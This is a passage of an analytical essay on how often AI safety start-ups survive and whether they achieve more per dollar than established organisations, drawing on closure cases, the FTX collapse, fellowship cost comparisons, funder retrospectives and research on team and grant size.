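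### Survival rates elsewhere

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe coined the term "liability of newness" for the tendency of new organisations to die more often than old ones. People in a new organisation have to work out their roles, and they make damaging mistakes while they learn. They often have to rely on colleagues they barely know. They also lack the steady relationships with customers or supporters that older organisations have built over years. Two researchers who met at an incubator and have never managed anybody face all of these problems.

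A grant can postpone the risk of closure. Later sociologists, among them Mark Fichman and Daniel Levinthal, pointed out that an organisation's starting resources protect it for a while, so the risk is low at first, rises to a peak and then falls. They called this the "liability of adolescence". Survival after 12 months is therefore very weak evidence that a start-up with 18 months of runway will last. A better test is whether it is still operating a year or so after its first grant has run out.

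The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks how long new workplaces stay open, but there are no comparable figures for AI safety organisations. About 80% of ordinary businesses' new workplaces are still open after one year, 70% after two, 60% after three, half after five and a third after ten. At those rates, about 16 of the 53 organisations in McAleese's table founded since 2021 would have closed by the time he counted, but he marks only one as closed. Many of the 53 are university groups or teams inside companies, which don't fail in the same way as ordinary businesses, so we should expect fewer than 16 closures, though one is still very low.

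Charities that grew out of small seed grants are a closer comparison. By March 2023, Charity Entrepreneurship had launched 23 in four years, with grants of $50,000 to $200,000 each. In *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023), it estimated that 40% were at least as cost-effective as the strongest charities in their fields, 40% were having some impact but less clearly, and 20% (four or five charities) "have already shut down or might in the future". The last figure combines charities that had closed with those that might, so it isn't really a closure rate.

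Readers were sceptical of the success rates. One called them "implausibly good", since the charities were young and the post was advertising for applicants. Joey Savoie, the incubator's co-founder, replied that good charities face much less competition than companies do, and that a charity spending $1 million a year could be a success, while an investor would consider a company of that size negligible. That is a fair explanation for a low failure rate, but it doesn't show that the reported rates are accurate. Giving What We Can's *AIM* reports that the programme had helped launch over 50 charities by 2025 and that they had raised more than $68 million, but Giving What We Can knew of no direct evaluation of the programme.

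The first cheques are similar in size to those in AI safety. Charity Entrepreneurship announced that four of its later charities had received $696,000 in total. That is an average of $174,000 each, near the top of BlueDot's range for Seed Grants. But the work is very different. The incubator's researchers assess hundreds of ideas before founders arrive, and one round that began with about 240 ended with four recommendations, according to Charity Entrepreneurship (2025). Many of the charities then deliver something with a track record, such as vaccination reminders, and can count the results. AI safety start-ups usually have newer ideas and vaguer measures of success, so more of them will probably fail.

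None of this shows whether the grants themselves keep organisations alive. The best evidence on that comes from YouWiN!, a Nigerian government business competition that drew almost 24,000 entries in 2011. The economist David McKenzie arranged for a lottery to pick some of the winners, and published the results in 2017 as *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*. Of the 1,841 semi-finalists in the lottery, 729 won grants averaging nearly $50,000. Because the winners were drawn at random, comparing them with the losers involves no selection effect. Among applicants who already had a business, winners were 20 percentage points more likely than losers to still be running it three years after applying. Among those who had applied with only a plan, winners were 37 points more likely to be running a business.

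These effects are very large and come from the strongest kind of study. But the Nigerian firms mostly spent the money on equipment and workers, which gave them something to sell. A bakery with a new oven keeps earning after the grant is gone, while a research nonprofit that spends its grant on salaries ends up with a paper and needs another donor. The trial therefore supports the claim that a large first grant gets organisations started, but it is much weaker evidence that such a grant keeps a nonprofit running in year four.

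Perhaps roughly half to four-fifths of AI safety start-ups that receive a first grant survive for five years. This is a guess, with the lower figure based on American businesses and the upper on a confident incubator. Start-ups founded recently may do better, because donors expect to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. If so, their survival rate will be a poor guide to survival in years with less funding.

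### Three closures

The Center for AI Policy closed because it ran out of money. It had lobbied the US Congress for strong legislation on catastrophic risks from AI, including a licensing system for the most powerful models. In about two years, it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and ran eight briefings. The Center's staff say three offices accepted their edits to draft bills.

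A former employee thinks the centre closed for several reasons. It had hired too quickly and put people in roles that didn't suit them, and two of the founding team left early. The former employee also blames funders for demanding more of advocacy groups than of research groups, and argues that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. Funders have some reason to be more careful with advocacy, because clumsy lobbying can make an issue partisan, whereas a weak research paper mostly goes unread. People who knew the funders told the former employee that the centre's own mistakes mattered more. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and a dataset that recorded only that the centre closed in 2025 wouldn't help them.

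AISafety.com began as a start-up to automate office work for companies with GPT-3, an early large language model, while collecting data for safety research. Its founder, Søren Elverlin, writes in *Retrospective* that he put in about $55,000 of his own money and took no salary. The Long-Term Future Fund added $50,000, on an application in which the chance of failure was estimated at 60%. He found one customer, which paid $1,300 a month for a trial project and was happy with it. Then the customer's own automation department started a rival project, and Microsoft prepared to build similar features into Office.

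The research idea failed as well. Elverlin had thought GPT-3's mistakes showed that language models in general couldn't reason strategically, which would have mattered for predicting when they become dangerous. Experiments with GPT-4 suggested that GPT-3 simply wasn't very capable. He stopped in April 2023, after 18 months. When a reader suggested that the team could have tested demand by doing the customer's work by hand before building the software, he agreed that they might then have failed faster, "which is highly desirable".

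A funder who gives $50,000 to a project with a stated 60% chance of failure shouldn't be disappointed when it fails. If applicants' estimates are accurate, about six in ten such projects should fail, and a funder could check this against its own records.

The Future of Humanity Institute was long established when it closed in April 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, and much of the early thinking about risks from advanced AI came out of it. Donors were giving more to its subject than ever when it closed, but the university's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020, and had later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

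The institute's age and famous host protected it from most causes of start-up failure, but the host could also close it. Founders who use a fiscal sponsor or set up inside a university accept a mild version of the same risk, because somebody else controls the bank account and the contracts. The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside the institute and became independent in 2021. McAleese lists it with 40 staff and the institute with 10.

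### The FTX collapse

The Center for AI Policy's funders each decided separately not to continue. In November 2022, by contrast, dozens of organisations lost the same funder in the same week. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had launched that February. It had given budgets to many regrantors and committed about $160 million across all its causes. Perhaps $32 million of that went to AI safety, including at least $18.7 million to named recipients. When FTX went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

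Organisations could also lose grant money they had already received, because American bankruptcy law lets creditors try to recover payments that a company made before it failed. For example, a start-up with $300,000 that spent $25,000 a month would have enough money for a year. If $200,000 of that had come from the fund and the directors set it aside in case they had to return it, the rest would last four months.

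Organisations with other donors coped. Redwood Research had received $6.6 million from the FTX fund, but Open Philanthropy gave it $10.7 million in the same year and $5.3 million the year after. The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, kept operating after saying it would return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers. Little is known about what happened to teams whose only funding was a promise from the fund.

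McAleese's table shows no clear damage from the loss of FTX money, though some would be expected. Of the 14 organisations in it that were founded in 2022, he marks only the New York University group as closed. Other donors may have replaced the money for nearly all of them, and Open Philanthropy did invite applications from people who had lost FTX funding. But somebody searching the web in 2025 would easily miss start-ups that the fund had promised to pay for and that folded within months.

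A shared funder also makes past survival a poor guide to future risk. Suppose 20 start-ups each have a 20% chance of losing their funding in any year. On average, four will lose it each year, whether they have separate donors or all share one. If they have separate donors who decide independently, the chance that ten or more lose funding in the same year is about 0.3%. If they share one donor, there is a 20% chance each year that all 20 lose it, and otherwise none do. Someone who studied them over three years without a loss would wrongly conclude that they were safe.

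### Endings that are not failures

Survival counts can mislead, because an organisation may disappear when its work moves elsewhere, or keep its name long after giving up its original goal.

| Organisation | What happened | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | Ran out of money | A package of internal documents for any successor |
| AISafety.com | The founder stopped the start-up | The name, now a directory of AI safety resources |
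| MIRI | Moved from technical research to communications and policy | The institute |
| Timaeus | Merged into Resolution | The team's research, in a much larger organisation |
| Effective Altruism Foundation | Inactive by 2025 | A similar mission at the Center on Long-Term Risk |
| Future of Humanity Institute | The university closed it | The Centre for the Governance of AI, already independent |

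AISafety.com and MIRI survive in the sense that their names are still in use. Timaeus and the Effective Altruism Foundation, a family of projects for reducing suffering, are the clearest survivors if the test is whether somebody is still doing the original work. A survival study should record both measures, since they pick out different organisations, along with who made the decision to stop. Mark Hager, Joseph Galaskiewicz and colleagues interviewed people from closed charities in Minneapolis and St Paul for *Tales From the Grave* (1996). Many blamed small size or lack of money, but some said that the charity had finished what it set out to do.

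Closing early can also be the right decision, and people around effective altruism tend to praise founders who do it and announce it publicly. *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an anonymous post, questions whether this praise has gone too far, since some good projects take years to show results, though the writer admits to low certainty. One example in the post is the Center for Effective Aid Policy, which Charity Entrepreneurship incubated and whose closure attracted a lot of attention.

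The opposite worry is that too few organisations close. A reader of Charity Entrepreneurship's 2023 figures suggested that the high success rate meant it should be backing riskier ideas. The incubator had considered this, but feared that weaker charities would take money from stronger ones. That objection is stronger where donors have a fixed sum to give. In AI safety, where funding is growing faster than the supply of founders, a funder whose start-ups nearly all survive should at least ask whether it is rejecting unusual ideas or renewing grants it should let lapse.

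## Do new organisations achieve more than established ones for the same money?

Nobody has properly compared what new and established AI safety organisations achieve with the same money. A start-up can stay open for five years and still achieve less than an established institution would have with its funding. Published research is the easiest output to count, but even then the ranking depends on the counting method.

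### Who publishes the research?

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 analysis, used an AI model to classify papers from their titles and abstracts. It covered the 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019. The model labelled 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety papers. A search of the full texts then linked about 600 of these to a safety organisation, training programme or funder.

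If each paper counts only for the organisation that led it, MATS comes first with 48 papers, ahead of Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If a paper counts for every organisation with an author on it, the AI companies lead, with 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. The first count favours MATS because a fellowship can get credit for a paper that only thanks it in the acknowledgments, while a company gets credit only if its own researchers led the work.

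The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a broader count of articles, puts Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford at the top. Among highly cited articles alone, Carnegie Mellon ranks first, and Oxford and the Chinese Academy of Sciences enter the top ten. None of these organisations is a start-up, but they all have far more money and staff than a start-up does.

Counting conference papers also favours some subjects. The 2026 analysis found 657 papers on interpretability but only nine on control, Redwood Research's speciality, and 26 on policy. By this measure, a good policy institute would appear to produce almost nothing. Most safety papers now come from researchers with no link to the listed organisations and funders. The share with a link fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of the 954 that could be checked in 2026.

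Citations have a similar bias, since a paper on a popular subject has more potential readers to cite it. Mentions in policy documents are no better, because officials may cite a report to justify something they had already decided to do. And some of the most useful safety work, such as a private warning to a company before it releases a model, may never become public.

Even a funder that knows what its money produced can struggle to judge the effect. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* follows up small grants by a popular blog, mostly outside AI. One paid for a survey on whether people accept trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The survey led to a published paper, but the blog's author couldn't tell whether it would change anyone's mind. Another supported a campaign for a new voting system in Seattle. The campaign's proposal lost, but a rival proposal that the city council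 had put on the ballot narrowly passed, and the author wasn't sure whether that counted as a success.

### Two fellowships compared

MATS and Anthropic's fellowship both pay people to do safety research under a mentor, so their costs are easier to compare than most. MATS grew out of a student project, while Anthropic is large enough to count as established. MATS co-director Kidd put the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800, compared with about $127,000 for Anthropic's four-month fellowship.

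MATS reports that it has supported over 500 researchers, who have co-written more than 160 papers. It also reports that about 80% of its alumni work in safety, and Anthropic reports that 65% of its fellows have published and 35% joined the company. The table uses these self-reported figures and applies today's cost per fellow to all past fellows.

| Measure | MATS | Anthropic fellowship | Anthropic's cost relative to MATS |
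|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per fellow | $41,000 | $127,000 | 3.1 times |
| Cost per week of the main programme | $3,400 | $7,300 | 2.2 times |
| Cost per paper (MATS) or per fellow who published (Anthropic) | $128,000 | $195,000 | 1.5 times |
| Cost per person working in safety (MATS) or hired by Anthropic | $51,000 | $363,000 | 7.1 times |

MATS looks cheaper in every row, but the gap ranges from 1.5 to seven times. The last two rows also compare different things. If 80% of Anthropic's fellows went into safety work anywhere, Anthropic's cost per person in safety work would be $159,000, which is about three times MATS's cost rather than seven.

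Neither cost is complete. The MATS figure is the cost of adding one fellow, so it may leave out much of the programme's fixed costs, and other employers pay many of its mentors. If it also leaves out the extension that most fellows take, MATS papers cost more than the table shows. Anthropic's figure leaves out mentors and staff. A single result that changed how Anthropic trains Claude could also matter more than all the other papers in the table, and cost per paper would not reflect that.

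### What funders found when they looked back

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is an old but still useful outside evaluation of early grants. Sempere searched online for the results of 23 grants that the fund had made at least two years earlier.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
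| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and they received about 41% of the money. If all six grants with unclear results had done well, the rate would be 74%. Sempere left out five other grants because of a perceived conflict of interest. He found the results a little disappointing, though perhaps about right for a fund that takes risks. He also noticed that people who had already done similar work seemed to do much better.

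One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Views of his new videos rose from about 20,000 each to 107,000. Sempere estimated that the grant cost about 7 cents per view, or perhaps 30 cents after giving Miles's other income some of the credit. That is cheap, but he noted that the grant's value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change, which he couldn't measure.

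Sempere's evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund doesn't show whether new projects achieved more than established ones for the same money. It left out the fund's first two rounds, which went mostly to established organisations and could have provided a comparison. Commenters also pointed out that the fund had already changed a lot by 2021. When the fund closed in 2026, its *Closing the LTFF* described its track record as mostly reflecting particular people's judgement. The fund's successor took a new name partly so that donors would judge the new team on its own results.

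Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) is a more recent review of the funder's own grants. One of its "top hits" is a $7,200 grant that funded the philosopher Rob Long for five weeks to study whether AI systems might be conscious. He later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of one of Anthropic's models. Another top hit is a $190,000 grant for a set of about 3,600 questions that researchers now use to test whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge.

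The featured grants come to about $740,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting had cost. Featuring only successes isn't necessarily misleading, because a few could justify the whole programme. But a donor would have to subtract what would have happened anyway from the value of those successes, then compare the rest with the full $5.2 million. Manifund was also raising money for more regranting when it wrote the review. It publishes a list of all its regrants, so others could examine the remaining 86%.

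### Does the field need more founders?

Without good data on results, people argue from what they have seen of the field. Marius Hobbhahn had just started Apollo Research when he argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (Hobbhahn, 2023) that existing organisations were turning away too many capable people. He guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places, depending on how much training an employer was willing to provide. He thought most of those turned away couldn't afford to work alone on short grants, and some would work on making AI more capable instead.

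If so, the field loses little when a start-up fails, because its staff would not otherwise have worked on safety. Hobbhahn suggested giving groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year, even if they began by repeating other people's experiments. He also answered the objection that a few exceptional researchers do most of the good and already have jobs. He argued that nobody can reliably identify those people in advance, and that they achieve more with a team.

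Hobbhahn acknowledged his bias as a founder, and he based his estimate on impressions from hiring. Ajeya Cotra, then in charge of technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, replied that grants to new organisations, particularly those with young founders, often brought complications that other grants didn't. She was also almost alone in evaluating such grants. Another reader thought existing organisations hired slowly because growth makes them harder to manage and slower to change direction. That supports Hobbhahn's case for new organisations, though each one also needs its own managers and supervisors, and supervisors are scarce.

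Apollo has since grown from eight people to about 40, so at least one organisation from that period could make use of more staff. But his claim that founders give up little applies to people without other options. A researcher who leaves a good safety job to start an organisation gives up much more.

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Ryan Kidd argued more broadly that a good founder multiplies other people's work by recruiting and training them, yet the field gives more status to researchers and prolific writers than to founders. He wanted the field to grow 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which requires growth of 33% to 78% a year. He estimated that the number of researchers in safety jobs was growing by 25% a year, which would make it only six times larger in that time.

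Kidd called his arguments "hot takes" and declared a conflict of interest as a founder. He also makes grants through Manifund, advises Halcyon Futures, and joined Catalyze Impact's board in 2026. He has seen many people try to start organisations, but he benefits if donors accept his arguments.

Oliver Habryka of Lightcone also wants more organisations but thought Kidd's reasons were weak. He argued that if the aim is just to employ more people, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and FAR.AI can hire plenty, though he thinks the consequences would often be bad. Kidd replied that a great founder would do more for the field by starting a research organisation or training programme than by working at one of those three.

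Habryka's second objection was that growth attracts people who learn to look good to selectors. Kidd had suggested that a larger field could keep its standards high by rejecting weak applicants. Habryka answered that rejected people don't just leave. He said they may feel that the field owes them something, and that some will work to make its selection less reliable.

Kidd hadn't felt much pressure of this kind. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and he said measures of its fellows' technical ability had kept rising. Habryka thought the typical fellow had become worse, and claimed that half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd rejected that claim. He thinks fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy, and he considers that a good thing.

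The falling acceptance rate doesn't settle the argument, because Habryka's theory also predicts more applicants who are good at applying. Mentors' ratings don't settle it either if the newer mentors mainly want machine learning skill. Habryka suggested looking at each mentor's ratings over time, which would help. MATS could also ask outsiders to judge early and recent fellows' work without knowing which year it came from. The judges would still have to agree on whether a strong engineer with little interest in strategy is a good safety researcher, which Kidd and Habryka disagree about.

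Habryka's strongest point is that founders need good judgement of their own, because a safety nonprofit has no customers to correct it and can attract money and staff for years while working on the wrong problem. He therefore wants founders to develop their own understanding of the risks and show it in public writing, or to spend a long time with a mentor who has done so. Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas on others, but not that they all need to publish research. Another commenter doubted Kidd's multiplier because a founder who recruits ten people has added little if those people drift towards easy but useless problems.

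### Do small teams have better ideas?

Some people expect start-ups to be more original because they are small. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, found support for this in a study of papers, patents and software. They measured whether later work replaced what came before or built on it:

disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

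Here, A is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its sources, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its sources, and C is the number that cite its sources but not the paper. Scores fell with each additional team member. According to the preprint, part of the difference was surely because small and large teams have different subjects and resources.

The finding is now disputed because large teams tend to cite more sources, and a longer reference list can lower a paper's score even when the discovery is the same. Suppose a paper has A = 6, B = 4 and C = 10, which gives a score of 0.1. If it had cited a few more old papers, two of the six might have moved from A to B, and 20 more papers might have been added to C. The score would then be (4 − 6) ÷ (4 + 6 + 30), or −0.05.

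Huang and Xie (2026, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*) randomly removed references until papers by small and large teams had reference lists of similar length. Disruption scores then rose with team size. They also designed a new measure that compares a paper with one source at a time and averages the results. Large teams scored higher on this measure too, and it was better at distinguishing prize-winning work from ordinary papers.

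Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new measure makes nearly all important work look disruptive. A Nobel Prize-winning paper that extended another group's discovery from rubidium to sodium scores −0.55 on the old measure and +0.61 on the new one, because the new measure's average gives obscure sources as much weight as the discovery the paper built on. They still found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, large teams were more likely to produce work that built strongly on earlier research.

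Neither result should count for much in an AI safety donor's decision. A small team isn't necessarily a small or new organisation, since three people at Google DeepMind can write a paper as easily as three founders can. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) also argues that small teams' most original work takes a decade or more to show its effect, so a donor who expects the critical period to come within a few years would gain little from it.

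### Many small grants or a few large ones?

Research on grant size is more consistent. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, compared 374 Canadian university researchers' grants with their publications and citations. They used the formula:

impact = *a* × funding^*b*

If *b* is below 1, doubling a grant less than doubles its impact. In animal biology, *b* was 0.4 for the number of papers, so a researcher with twice the money would publish about 32% more. Estimates of *b* varied between fields and measures, but none was significantly above 1. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers.

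Fortin and Currie also asked whether large grants produced more outstanding papers. The best paper by a researcher with twice the average funding should receive 58% more citations than the best paper by a researcher with average funding. But a donor could fund two researchers at the average level for the same money, and one of them often does much better than the other. On average, the well-funded researcher's best paper had 14% fewer citations than the best paper from such a pair. Pairs also produced 20% more papers that were highly cited.

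*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on whether to concentrate research money or spread it out. According to Research Professional News's summary, this literature makes a fairly strong case against heavy concentration, but funders also seem able to spread money too thinly. *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* found that the smallest grants in life science and medicine produced the most new topics for the money.

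The Canadian study supports spreading money across many researchers at established institutions more directly than it supports founding new organisations. The researchers already had university posts, so a small grant could go on students and supplies, whereas a start-up has to spend its first money on salaries, insurance and somewhere to work.

There are also arguments for larger groups. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reports that earlier research found a minimum useful size of about five to eight people, but no conclusive evidence that growing beyond it makes a group more efficient. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that concentrated funding can pay for expensive shared facilities, which in AI safety mainly means computing. One large team can afford an experiment that ten small teams splitting the same money may not be able to run.

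### Working inside or outside an AI company

A donor seldom has to choose between funding a start-up and funding a safety team inside an AI company, because the company pays its own staff. The choice matters more to a researcher deciding where to work. Coefficient Giving hopes to recruit some company staff as founders, and they would give up a lot by leaving.

Staff at an AI company can study a model before its release and may be able to change how the company trains it. They have colleagues who know how it was built and far more computing power than most nonprofits. If they find a better safety method, the company can adopt it the same month, while an outsider first has to persuade the company to consider it.

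Money can close part of the gap with AI companies. Resolution's $160 million grant is the largest AI safety grant in Coefficient Giving's history, though only $108 million is certain and the rest depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says it wants to work at closer to the companies' pace. It will pay well above nonprofit rates, but it won't match the shares that companies give their staff, and it plans no large training runs. So even with this grant, Resolution won't be able to build a leading model and make changes to it from the start.

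Outsiders can publish results that embarrass a company, compare models from several developers and advise governments without having an employer's product to defend. Their findings are also easier to trust. OpenAI's staff could presumably have investigated the Hugging Face breach with better access than Redwood had, but readers would have had more reason to doubt the result. Outsiders still need a company's permission for much of this work, and a start-up that depends on testing contracts may hesitate to criticise its customers.

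Habryka thinks safety work inside the leading companies has achieved very little. He considers Kimi K2, a Chinese model, about as safe as Anthropic's models, and believes company researchers come under pressure to understate the danger. Kidd disagrees and would like more people working on safety at Anthropic. Kimi's developers could learn from methods that other companies had published, which weakens Habryka's comparison. If they did, the models' similar behaviour would suggest that safety work spreads between companies.

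The two groups also work together. Google DeepMind led only 42 of the 107 safety papers its researchers helped write. But *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of 200 papers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were more insular than universities and nonprofits. A start-up with a few contacts inside a company may have more influence on that company's models than a start-up with twice the budget and no contacts there.

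### A few successes can decide the average

Start-ups could achieve more on average than established institutions even if most start-ups achieved less. Suppose a donor has $10 million for 50 first grants of $200,000 each. One unit of value is what an established institution would achieve with $200,000. The chances and values below are invented.

| Result of one first grant | Chance | Value | Contribution to the average |
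|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Some useful work | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| A solid organisation | 9% | 2 | 0.18 |
| A very large success | 1% | 70 | 0.70 |
| All start-ups | 100% | | 1.03 |

Nine in ten of these start-ups do worse than the established institution, but the average start-up does slightly better. More than two-thirds of the value comes from the rarest result. The average falls to 0.68 if the chance of that result is 0.5%, and rises to 1.73 if it is 2%.

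The value of a large success should also be reduced by what its later funding could have achieved elsewhere. If a start-up goes on to spend $20 million, and an established institution could have produced 100 units with that money, the start-up must produce 170 units in total to have a net value of 70. Counting only the first $200,000 would make early grants seem far better than they are.

A safety start-up can also do damage far greater than the value of its grant, for example by speeding up AI development, whereas an investor can't lose more than the original investment. If one start-up in 200 did as much harm as the biggest success does good, the average would fall from 1.03 to 0.68.

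Manifund's 53-fold return on Timaeus depends just as heavily on one number, the share of Resolution's grant credited to Timaeus, which *When you donate can matter more than where* puts at 20%. If that share were below about 14%, the early grant to Timaeus would no longer repay the whole cost of Manifund's regranting. Even at 20%, it would fall just short if we counted only the $108 million that Resolution is sure to receive.

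The donor with 50 start-ups would have a 61% chance of seeing no very large success. The group would then produce about 17 units, against 50 from the established institution, and the donor might reasonably but wrongly conclude that start-ups were a waste of money. With one very large success, the group would produce about 86 units and look very successful. Reliably distinguishing a 1% chance of such a success from a 2% chance would take the results of roughly 1,000 start-ups, whereas Kidd estimated in 2025 that about 150 organisations were promoting AI safety.
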